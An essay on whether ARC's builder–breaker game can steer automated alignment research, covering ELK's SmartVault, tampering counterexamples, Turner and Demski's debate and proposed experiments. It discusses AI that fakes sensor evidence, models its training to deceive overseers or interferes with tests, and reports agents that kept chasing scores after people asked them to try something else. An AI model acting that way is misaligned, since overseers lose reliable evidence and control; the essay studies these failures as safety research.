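ARC had hoped that mechanistic estimators could always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after n runs is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the sum of its squared errors over all n finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) describes several problems for which this is true, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, found a counterexample to the general conjecture and proved it correct.

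AI systems settled many other open mathematical questions in 2026, including the AdaBoost question and many of the randomly chosen conjectures described earlier. Like ARC's conjecture, these problems were stated precisely enough for a proof to settle them. ARC played the builder when it proposed that the speedup was always possible, and the model played the breaker, but nobody had to judge whether the counterexample was plausible. The original principle, which requires estimators only to match sampling, is still open.

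## Would the format stop automated researchers from settling for empirical fixes?

Once OpenAI's model had proved its counterexample correct, ARC could not keep the conjecture on the grounds that it usually held. Someone who favours the builder–breaker format might hope that it would discipline alignment research in the same way:

1. Agents look for whatever their task rewards.
2. An empirical fix can pass every test and still fail in a plausible case.
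3. Under the builder–breaker format, a method with such a case earns nothing.
4. Agents given this format will therefore look for methods that come with a reason to work in cases nobody has tested.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these three premises alone. A method loses its reward only if a breaker describes the failing case and the judge accepts it. There may also be no better method for the agents to find.

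### Testing the premises

The first premise is mostly right. In the experiments described earlier, some agents kept pursuing their scores after people asked them to try something else. Changing the rules can also change what agents propose. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues had agents accept a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In audits, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

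Habit, as well as reward, affects which methods agents try. In the main sycophancy run, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same technique, which came from the best-known research on the problem. Agents might also rely on familiar ideas in a builder–breaker game, whatever its rules reward.

The second premise is true, but it shows only that a fix can fail. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, remarks that he can be confident, before ever handing Bob a butcher knife, that Bob will not stab him with it. Tests can be good evidence about situations nobody has tried, as long as those situations do not differ from the tested ones in some way that matters. Christiano and colleagues worry that AI surpassing people would be such a difference. A method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could stop working very quickly, leaving little time to find another.

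The third premise holds only for flaws breakers can find, and breakers may share blind spots. The rule also excludes some useful methods. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* accepts that the hopes behind the proposals "may hold in practice". A method with a good but incomplete reason gets the same ruling as a method with no reason, so an agent gains nothing by turning a poor explanation into a fairly good one.

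### Patching one counterexample at a time

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse and reports what is in stock. The builder proposes training it with surprise inspections of the shelves. The breaker objects that inspectors can't reach the top shelves, so the AI could learn to be truthful only about the lower ones. The builder adds a drone to inspect the top shelves. The breaker points out that the AI controls the drone's charger and could keep it grounded, so the builder gives the drone a separate charger. The breaker then says the AI could predict the drone's flights from the delivery schedule, so the builder randomizes them.

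Each reply is sensible, and the method now handles every case on the record. But it has become a list of precautions, none of which explains why the AI would be truthful about a part of the warehouse that neither player has thought of. The builder has fitted the method to the record, much as an agent might fit a model to a benchmark.

Several researchers' proposals for protecting the diamond form a similar chain. One proposal was to install extra sensors whose readings the AI does not have to predict, and to show those readings to the people who answer the training questions. ARC replied that the reporter could also infer these readings and then answer as a person who had seen everything would.

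Another proposal was to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, so that people could consult many sensors without building them. But in training, every description would be of a real sensor. The model might treat a description of a nonexistent sensor only as evidence that something odd had happened to the data.

Another weakness of the earlier proposal to let an AI suggest experiments is that an experiment might produce its evidence by tampering with a room that had been fine. To avoid this, people might suspect a room only if a short sequence of actions exposes a problem. ARC's counterexample is an AI that needs 10N + 100 steps for tampering that takes N steps to undo. If the tampering took 200 steps, undoing it takes 10, so a short sequence can expose it. If it took 3,100 steps, undoing it takes 300. If faking evidence of tampering in an untouched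 room takes only 200 steps, the corrupted room would look less suspicious than the untouched one.

ARC's contest paid for patches of this kind. That made sense for a contest meant to help people understand the problem, and ARC limited the cost by not promising a separate prize for each of a person's proposals. But an agent rewarded for every version that survived the old cases could keep adding precautions indefinitely. Methods can also become complicated when agents are graded by a score. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods grew more complex over a run, but among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

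A blanket ban on patches would not work. Christiano himself moved from human feedback to AI assistants, and then to imitative generalization, by looking for something that would handle the latest failure. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he told Shah there were no "clean lines" between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

The game could instead test the builder's method on unseen cases. The breaker would write five versions of a case and show the builder only one, and the judge would try the revised method on the other four. In the warehouse example, the AI in those four versions might ground the drone, fog its lens, lock an aisle or swap the labels on the boxes. A builder who had only given the drone its own charger would fail.

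### Buying success with assumptions

A builder proposes training two reporters separately and trusting an answer only when they agree. The breaker describes a world in which both reporters learn to simulate a person. The builder replies that this case doesn't count, because the proposal assumes that separately trained networks make independent mistakes, and the reporters in the breaker's world don't.

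If the judge allows this assumption, the builder wins without solving the problem, because the method works only if the assumption is true. This one is probably false, because different language models often choose the same wrong answer.

Even the assumptions Christiano allows himself as a last resort can be sweeping. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence.

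Some assumptions are easier to accept because people can check them. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he would be "thrilled" if his scheme depended on clearly defined, measurable quantities. For example, people might measure whether safe training costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as ordinary training. He thinks it is unusually easy to confirm that models can do a task, because if today's models can do it, future models probably can too. By the same reasoning, an assumption that models *cannot* do something, such as recognize a test, becomes riskier as models improve.

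A judge could therefore ask what experiment would refute each assumption, and whether the assumption would be more or less likely to hold for a more capable model. The judge would accept the method only after somebody had done the experiments. The game would then give empirical researchers specific questions, and its outcome would depend on their answers.

### Reaching a stalemate

After forty rounds, the builder says, "Case 12 defeats everything I can think of. How likely is it?" The breaker replies that it doesn't know, and that it only has to show the case is possible. The budget runs out, and the game ends without an accepted method.

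The developer still has a model to release next month. It chooses a tampering detector that the judge rejected in round 3, because the detector caught 98 percent of the tampering in tests.

The developer has settled for an empirical fix even though the agents have not. The record of the game is little help in choosing one, because a list of worst-case rulings does not show which of forty rejected methods is least likely to fail. ARC thought it would be interesting to look for the most probable failures and estimate their probability, but did not attempt this in its replies to the proposals. People can also return to what works in tests before they reach a complete stalemate, as the leading entrants did with sampling in Phase 1 of ARC's public contest.

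A stalemate would be more useful if the agents finished by listing the rejected methods, each with the weakest assumption that would make it work. The developer could then choose the method with the safest assumption and would know what to watch for after release.

### Why experiments still need an argument

If the game keeps leading back to experiments, developers might prefer to let agents invent safety methods and simply test the results. *Automation collapse*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this would save people less work than it appears to. It compares three ways of automating safety research:

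| Who writes the safety algorithm | What people check |
|---|---|
| People, with AI filling in the details | That the details cannot make the algorithm unsafe |
| AI | The results of experiments |
| AI | The results of experiments and the AI's reasoning |

The argument concerns developers who let AI write the algorithm and check only the results:

1. A research agent trains models however it likes, and experiments of a known kind decide whether they are safe.
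2. The developers want to be as confident in the result as they would be in a good algorithm that people had written.
3. They could become confident by understanding what the agent did and why it should work, but then they would be checking its reasoning as well as its results.
4. Otherwise, they need a good reason to believe that the agent, its working environment and the experiments would together catch an unsafe model.
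5. If they have such a reason, they have in effect written a safety algorithm themselves and left the details to AI. It needs the same safety argument as any other algorithm written by people.

In that safety argument, the developers have to address the familiar problems that the people who check the experiments might make systematic mistakes, and that each step of the agent's work might look safe while the whole is not. If the developers believe the agent will not try hard enough to find the loopholes in their tests, they have to explain why.

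*Automation collapse* does not oppose this kind of automation, which could still be much faster than human research. It recommends writing the safety argument before the work begins and asking whether a simpler system would be enough. For example, developers might be able to train one model to rewrite situations until another model misbehaves, rather than build a research agent that designs elaborate traps for a suspect model.

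One commenter generalized the argument. People can't conclude from a procedure's outputs that it is safe unless they have an argument for why those outputs would show this. If the outputs are themselves arguments, people also need a reason to think they would accept only good ones. A developer who relied on the builder–breaker game would therefore need a safety argument for the game itself, including how thoroughly the breakers search and how often the judge is wrong. Unlike a benchmark score, the game at least produces written reasons that people can examine.

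### Carlsmith's case for experiments first

Carlsmith counts ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge as conceptual research, and he thinks people have a fairly poor record of evaluating research of that kind. Disagreements in philosophy and futurism, for example, tend to last much longer than those in the experimental sciences.

He is more optimistic about automating empirical research. Experiments on AI models are unusually convenient, because researchers can examine and alter a model's internals and repeat their tests at computer speed. Agents could do an enormous number of these experiments, and some of the results would help people evaluate conceptual research. Researchers could, for instance:

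- plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps these people notice them;
- keep recent results in a specialist field out of a model's training data, then see whether non-specialists can use the model to reproduce them;
- train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, as evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for anyone to mark.

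Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances that they cannot test. He compares this to automating physics, which might not require much new physics. He still expects that reaching a safe superintelligence will require conceptual research.

Researchers can start with experiments without settling for empirical fixes. Much of the research Carlsmith has in mind is ordinary science, in which people look for the explanation of a result and use it to make new predictions. He also considers the worry that developers who adjust a model until a lie detector stops going off may only have hidden the lies. He thinks this depends partly on whether they train the model against the detector or use the detector only to check the finished model.

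His plan is weakest at the step from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. Bowkis and colleagues imagine training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design good new ones. If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the training may not work, and people could not tell unless they could already judge the new designs. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that some alignment tasks may have no outcome that people can safely observe. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world given the chance, and that a scheming model could interfere with experiments.

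His order still seems right for the builder–breaker game. The game depends on a judge whose accuracy nobody has measured, and experiments with planted mistakes could measure it. In the meantime, agents could play the game on small problems, where a bad ruling does little harm.

### When settling makes sense

An unexplained fix may be good enough when failures are noticeable and easy to correct, but not when they could be hidden or irreversible. Christiano and colleagues thought it unnecessarily dangerous to rely on more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

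But insisting on a worst-case method might leave developers with nothing, since Christiano gave only even odds that any big theoretical insights were coming. He had paused his own theory work for a while to help start applied work. In *My research methodology*, he wants both kinds of work to continue in parallel, partly so that researchers get practice with real systems and learn early about any facts that make alignment easier or harder than expected.

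Christiano did not expect a proof of safety, and he thought most of the work would still be practical even if theorists found a very good algorithm. People would have to measure the quantities the algorithm relied on, adapt it to the messy way developers actually train models, collect data and fix bugs.

He would want testers to attack the algorithm with hostile inputs before anyone used it where a failure could be catastrophic. He would also want them to make the training as bad as the safety argument's conditions allow. If the argument is sound, the resulting model should still be safe.

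Christiano told a critic that his overall optimism did not come mostly from hopes for new alignment technology. He also thought it much more likely than the critic did that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. If he is right, good empirical fixes for those early systems could matter more than a worst-case method that arrives too late.

A task format could put empirical fixes in a category of their own and list the known cases in which each would fail. Developers could then use a fix without mistaking it for a solution to the original problem, and agents would still have a reason to look for something better.

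### A comparison that would test the claim

Nobody appears to have compared the two formats directly. A fair comparison would give the same agents the same problem, background reading and computing budget, and change only the format. Researchers would also need to know the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge, or research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff.

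Another option is a simulated SmartVault. The researchers would always know where the simulated diamond was, but the training labels would cover only the tampering that a viewer could notice. The experiment might go like this:

1. A separate team programs twenty kinds of tampering and keeps them secret from the agents, the breakers and the judge.
2. In half of the runs, agents try to raise a reporter's score on a set of tests. In the other half, they play the builder–breaker game and receive only the judge's rulings. All of the agents can check that their programs run.
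3. Each run submits one method as a program, with a prediction of where it will fail. The researchers seal both before any final testing, just as Chen and colleagues froze their agents' papers before the results came in.
4. The researchers train a reporter with each method and count how many of the twenty kinds of tampering it reports honestly.

With 30 runs per format and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each format, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 5 points. The experiment would then have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

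The researchers should also compare each method's worst result, because a reporter that handles nineteen kinds of tampering and always misses the twentieth does not meet the worst-case criterion, whatever its average.

Anyone testing the format would have to decide in advance how to count games that end in a stalemate. Leaving them out would make the format look better than it is, since only the successful builders would count. A fairer test would have the builder in each stalemate submit its best rejected method, since a developer would probably use that one.

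If reporters from the game detected more of the hidden tampering, that would be good evidence that the format leads agents to better methods, especially if they did no better on the ordinary tests. If both groups of reporters detected the same amount but the game's agents wrote more convincing explanations, the agents would have become better at arguing without finding better methods. If most games ended in stalemate and the rejected methods did no better than those from the scored runs, a developer would have little reason to prefer the game.

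## Does the format fix one contestable view of the problem?

Even if the game led agents to better methods, those methods would address the problem as ARC stated it. Someone who thinks ARC misjudged where the danger lies, or how much overhead is acceptable in a safety method, might have little use for them, even after many well-played rounds.

### What the players accept before the first move

The version of the game about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) settles at least five things in advance.

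In the ELK game, the builder must propose a way of training one model. Some optimists whom Christiano and colleagues had spoken to would rather not train the strongest models yet. They would train weaker AIs on tasks that people can divide into understandable pieces, then use those AIs to reach a safer position, perhaps by having them solve alignment. The builder cannot propose this, so the game leaves out research on what we could achieve with weaker systems.

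A model that doesn't report everything it knows is dangerous in the ELK game's SmartVault because the vault's AI searches for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he argues that developers should train an AI to care about diamonds rather than about somebody's evaluation of how many diamonds a plan will produce. An AI that cared about the diamond would have no motive to fake the video. Turner's approach calls for research on how rewards shape a network's goals, but the ELK game fixes the planner's goal in advance.

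The game assumes that there is a fact about what the model knows. Some philosophers, such as Paul Churchland, have denied that even people have beliefs in the ordinary sense. A more modest sceptic could say that different parts of a network may carry conflicting information about the diamond, so there is no single answer to report. As one informal sign of knowledge, Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the network's computation that reliably tracks the fact and thereby improves the network's predictions. They put off the question of what "honesty" and "understanding" really mean until a method survives all the clear cases, so the game excludes research on that question only for now.

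The method must be competitive. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski imagines someone with no training who has one day to design a bridge that won't fall down. The best option is probably to deliver no design, and he thinks the same is true of powerful AI, if not building it is an option. Anyone who expects governments to make developers wait for a slower method, or pay for a more expensive one, can drop the competitiveness requirement. The requirement excludes slow and expensive methods, as well as research on how to make them affordable.

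In the builder–breaker format, one plausible failure disqualifies a method. Christiano and colleagues describe people who see less need for such a strict rule because they expect ELK to be easy in practice. On this view, training a reporter on questions with known answers may produce an honest one rather than a human simulator. The rule excludes research on how often human simulators appear and on combining methods that each fail occasionally.

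ARC made these choices knowingly. Its report lists topics that ELK leaves out, including the complexity of human values, the incentives of powerful optimizers, and milder forms of optimization. Christiano and colleagues expected some of these topics to come up again, and thought they would be easier to handle given a concrete case that needed a solution. They also recommended the game as one part of a portfolio, with other researchers presumably making different assumptions.

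### Turner's diamond

In a reply to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Turner objects mainly to the game's effect over many rounds. Each time the breaker describes a speculative danger, the builder considers only methods that would work if the danger were real, so the choice of methods keeps narrowing. Turner thinks this leads players into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", where they can lose touch with the real problem. He gives the hope for worst-case solutions as an example.

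He illustrates this with a diamond of his own:

1. Developers train a network to predict data and imitate people. Turner conjectures that it will know about training in general but will not model its own training in detail.
2. They then reward it for approaching a diamond, but not for approaching other objects.
3. The first updates strengthen whatever led the network to the diamond. If this was its concept of a diamond, it begins to pursue diamonds.
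4. Pursuing diamonds already earns the reward, so later updates have little left to correct. The network never acquires the rival motive of pleasing the training process.

A breaker would point out that a network with the rival motive would earn the same reward. Turner agrees that his argument may fail and that people should keep this in mind. But he often sees players conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot work and start designing complicated schemes to stop the network from modelling its feedback. He would rather ask which training conditions lead a network to model its feedback. Researchers could look for the features that drive an imitation-trained agent's decisions, reward the agent, and see which of those features the reward strengthens.

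Turner also distinguishes choosing a method to use from choosing one to study. Suppose his recipe has a 40 percent chance of working. Nobody should use it on a powerful AI tomorrow, but it might be well worth studying if a three-month experiment could raise that chance to 90 percent or lower it to 5 percent. A breaker who rejects the recipe today treats uncertainty that research could reduce as if it were permanent.

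### Where the exchange ends

Demski replied that the game is more like a search through a tree of proposals. A counterexample lowers a player's estimate of one branch, but the player can come back to that branch if the others go badly. The builder can also answer the breaker with Turner's own argument about early updates, or test an assumption by experiment. If players treat every counterexample as decisive and never return to a branch, Demski would blame the players. He asked why the game would make them do this.

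Turner largely accepted this. He said he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version. He also agreed that most of his point was that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty.

However, Demski was defending his own version of the game, in which the probability of a counterexample matters. Under ARC's worst-case rule, that probability is irrelevant, so a builder who showed that a case was very unlikely would still lose. The rules sketched earlier for AI agents have the same problem, and they also give the builder no turn to run an experiment. Turner's objection therefore still applies to these versions.

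ARC counts the narrowing as an advantage. Christiano and colleagues argue that if there is any way to win their game, aiming at the more ambitious goal "greatly narrows the search space". This saves the builder a lot of time if a worst-case method exists, but otherwise the builder is searching a small region that contains no such method. Christiano gave the two possibilities roughly equal odds.

Turner and Demski still disagreed about networks. Demski suspects that a large enough network contains, by chance, small parts that model its training alongside parts that respond to diamonds. Training would then have to favour one kind over the other, but the reward does not distinguish them. Turner expects training to begin with simple features, such as detectors for edges in an image, which influence everything that develops later. The network might eventually model its training and even deceive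 people, but not at the start.

Demski said that a simplicity measure that reliably ruled out models of the training process would basically solve the problem of deceptive AI for him, but he knows of none. Even the shortest program that fits a large amount of data about our universe might contain a model of that universe, including the training process.

Turner objected that Demski's argument would count against every possible reward, including a perfect one. Another commenter welcomed this implication as perhaps the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard, but Turner replied that he thought the argument was bogus.

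They also differed on what would happen if a network acquired both motives. Turner thinks this could be fine, because a network can value several things and its desire for diamonds would still affect its plans. Demski replied with an example in which an agent is unsure which of two scales measures what is valuable:

| | Value on scale 1 | Value on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 |
| Option B | 2 | 1 |

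If the agent gives scale 1 a probability of 51 percent, option B has an expected value of 1.51 and option A has 1.49. An agent that maximizes expected value always chooses B, the same choice it would make if scale 2 did not exist. An agent that bargained between the scales would flip a coin. Demski sees no reason to expect bargaining by default, whereas Turner expects several motives to influence each plan. Researchers could use small networks with two known motives to test these views.

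Demski is wary of such tests because future systems may differ greatly from current ones. He compares the tests to exploring one side of a hill to learn what is on the other. He also wants unusually rigorous arguments, because humanity may get only one attempt. The exchange gives a good reason to let builders run experiments, but it does not show how much to trust the results.

### Which assumptions belong to the game

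A developer can change most of the five assumptions and keep the game:

| Assumption | Where it comes from | A version without it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a way of training one model | ELK | Allow any plan that prevents the harm |
| The danger is unreported knowledge | ELK | Ask for an AI that wants the right things |
| There is a fact about what the model knows | ELK | Judge only what the model does, as in the backdoor game |
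| The method is competitive | ARC's general aims | Allow any cost, but require an estimate |
| One plausible failure disqualifies | The worst-case criterion | Accept a low enough probability of failure |

The game itself assumes that someone can describe a method before trying it, that a critic can express the method's flaws as cases, and that a judge can rule on those cases. Those assumptions suit a researcher who already has a proposal, but an agent that plans to spend a week exploring a network's internals for anything odd has nothing for the breaker to attack.

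The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself changed several of the other assumptions. Its newer plan, based on estimating the probability of a catastrophe, tolerates some risk of failure and does not require the model to answer questions honestly. But the plan still needs a precise account of which behaviour is good, which Winer of ARC considers the most neglected part of its agenda. The ELK game had the same gap, because it also left out the complexity of human values.

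### Arguing for a probability

Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* had already allowed a safety argument to conclude either that something will not happen or that it is extremely unlikely. His *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* allows probabilistic conclusions in the game too. The builder can argue, for instance, that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million. If the breaker's case seems too unlikely to matter, the builder has to state an assumption about its probability, and the breaker can then attack that assumption.

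Suppose the builder's plan works if at least one of ten fair coins lands heads. The breaker proposes the case where they all land tails. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which is too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the builder could safely ignore the all-tails case. Under the worst-case criterion, the breaker would win with either number of coins, unless the judge ruled a billion tails implausible.

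Demski warns that one unlikely case may be a sign of many more. If a breaker could describe fifty independent failures, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one would be about 22 percent. A judge who dismissed each failure as too unlikely would accept a dangerous plan.

This version also lets the builder use backups. Demski defines a plan's safety margin as the number of assumptions that can fail while a sound argument for safety remains. His example has three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair of assumptions. Any one assumption can fail, so the margin is one. If each assumption is independently 90 percent likely to be true, a single argument has an 81 percent chance of holding, but the chance that at least one of the three holds is about 97 percent. Demski adds that people could inflate the margin by counting weak arguments.

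One design that he admires, the quantilizer, is a milder form of optimization, one of the topics that ELK leaves out. A quantilizer does not look for the best possible action. It considers the actions a trusted person might take, ranks them, and picks at random from the top share q. If the person would cause a catastrophe with probability p, the quantilizer does so with a probability of at most

p / q,

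even if every catastrophic action is in the top share. With p at one in a million and q at 1 percent, the limit is one in 10,000. A breaker in a worst-case game could reject the design by describing a catastrophic action that it might pick. In a probabilistic game, the breaker would have to show that p was higher than the builder had assumed, or that one in 10,000 was too dangerous.

The judge's task is harder in this version because deciding whether a story's probability is one in a thousand or one in a million takes more knowledge than deciding whether the story is coherent. The forecasting errors that language models share would also directly affect these rulings.

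### Starting from the whole problem

Demski also recommends playing the game for a while on the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe before choosing one part of it. Researchers have named many parts, such as giving an AI the right values and limiting its side effects, but they have no agreed plan for combining the solutions. Someone who works on one part cannot be confident that solving it will help.

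In his exercise, a player first looks for a vague but plausible plan in plain English. The player then notes which words need a clearer definition before anyone could judge the plan, tries to define them, and sees which other unclear words turn up. For example, a builder might propose an AI that always accepts correction. A breaker could ask whether the AI may influence the person who corrects it, and the builder would have to work out what counts as influence. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* describes much the same game, in which a player may start over with a new idea.

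A commenter on Demski's post believed that nobody had yet divided alignment into even two parts that people could solve separately. If the commenter is right, a developer could give each of a hundred teams of agents a different part and find that their solutions do not fit together.

A broad question can leave a judge with too little to rule on. ARC's narrow problem produced specific proposals and objections, while a plan for all of alignment may stay vague for a long time. A developer could have a few teams play the game on the whole problem and use their results to revise the narrower problems given to the other teams.

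### Turning the moves into experiments

Some researchers would go further than Demski and turn theoretical moves into experiments on current models. They argue that a method can fail in the worst case and still work for the systems people build. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in general, but it is easy if the cities all lie on a circle, because the shortest route goes round the circle. Real neural networks might similarly be an easy case for a method that ARC's breakers would reject.

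Several of the moves described so far would translate well:

| Move in the game | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The reporter might simulate a person | Train reporters on labels from people who cannot see part of the truth, and count how often they repeat the people's mistakes |
| The network might pursue reward instead of diamonds | After training, put the diamond in one place and the signal of reward in another, and see where the agent goes |
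| A larger network might behave differently | Repeat both tests at several sizes, and predict the next result before training the next network |

The last row partly addresses Demski's worry about the far side of the hill. A run of correct predictions would be evidence that behaviour changes smoothly with size, but it would not rule out a sudden change later or a model that recognizes the tests.

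Christiano and colleagues started with theory for practical reasons. In 2021, models were too weak to show many of the failures that worried them, and they feared there would be little time between the first useful experiments and an urgent need for a solution. Models have improved enormously since then, so some experiments on these failures may now be possible. Theory is still useful for choosing them because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, people can work out what to measure once they know where a training strategy could fail.

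### Thousands of agents with one problem statement

If a few researchers adopt a mistaken framing, the damage is limited because they can drop it. Agents given that framing as the rules of a task may not drop it, since agents in earlier runs kept returning to their original instructions.

Agents sometimes change methods. Chen and colleagues found that in 95 percent of attempts to reduce power seeking, their agents trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents began with a different technique and switched to this one when it scored higher. Agents can learn from a score that another method works better, but they won't learn from a score or a judge's ruling that they should have been working on another problem.

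The evidence on whether a wider range of ideas helps is mixed. Wen and colleagues got much better results when each agent began with a different suggestion. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the breadth of their agents' ideas and the agents' scores, and the human ideas they tried as starting points did not help. But both studies varied the ideas and kept the problem fixed, so neither tested whether a second framing of the problem would help.

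A simple model shows why numbers matter. Suppose there are three framings, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being sound. If a framing is sound, n agents working within it find a good method with probability 1 − e^(−n/1000), and if it is unsound they never do. The chance of finding at least one good method is then:

| Number of agents | All in one framing | Divided equally among three |
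|---|---|---|
| 300 | 13% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 87% |

The numbers are invented, and real framings would probably share some mistakes, which would reduce the advantage of dividing the agents. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Dividing the agents hardly matters when there are few of them, because labour is the main constraint. When there are many, adding more to the first framing soon stops helping, and the remaining risk is that this framing is the wrong one.

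Developers could also let agents challenge the problem statement. An agent that keeps losing would have a motive to blame the rules, so a challenge should name a method that a rule excludes and propose a way to test whether that method is worth pursuing. A person would decide whether to change the rule. If many agents independently challenged the same rule, developers would have a reason to review it, though copies of one model might all object for the same bad reason.

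### Measuring the effect

Nobody appears to have measured how much an alignment problem statement narrows what agents propose, but Wen and colleagues have a suitable measure. They had Claude sort their agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering, and calculated the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₁₁ log₂ p₁₁),

where each p is the share of ideas in one family. If 24 of 32 proposals belong to one family and eight to another, H is about 0.81 bits. If the proposals are spread evenly over eight families, H is 3 bits.

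An experiment could use four problem statements:

| Statement | What the builder must achieve | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An honest reporter | No plausible failure |
| 2 | An honest reporter | A low enough probability of failure |
| 3 | A safe diamond, by any means | No plausible failure |
| 4 | A safe diamond, by any means | A low enough probability of failure |

Each statement would go to 64 teams with the same model, reading and budget, and half of those teams would face a breaker. People who did not know which statement a proposal came from would sort all the proposals together into families, because a list of families based on ELK research alone might lump unfamiliar ideas into one category. The researchers could then shuffle the proposals among the statements thousands of times to see how often chance alone produced equally large differences in entropy.

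Statements 3 and 4 permit more kinds of answer, so they should produce a wider spread almost automatically. Comparing statements 1 and 2 is more informative because the builder can propose the same methods under both. The worst-case criterion would explain a narrower spread under statement 1 than under statement 2, and the game would explain a narrower spread among the teams that faced a breaker.

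A narrower spread is not necessarily worse, since the game is supposed to eliminate bad ideas. The researchers would therefore also have to test the proposals, perhaps in the simulated SmartVault described earlier. If Turner's objection is right, some of the methods missing from the worst-case teams' proposals would do well there.

The agents may also pick up ARC's framing from their training data, so some teams should get a description of the vault that avoids ARC's vocabulary. Asking a model to write the alternative statements could reintroduce the same framing. When Wen and colleagues had Claude prepare a large pool of research ideas in advance, the pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this.

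To test whether agents can drop an assumption, the researchers could announce halfway through that cost no longer matters, then compare the agents' next proposals with those of new teams that never had a cost limit. If the original teams kept proposing only cheap methods, the old limit would still be shaping their work. People cling to old assumptions too, so a group of human researchers should get the same announcement.
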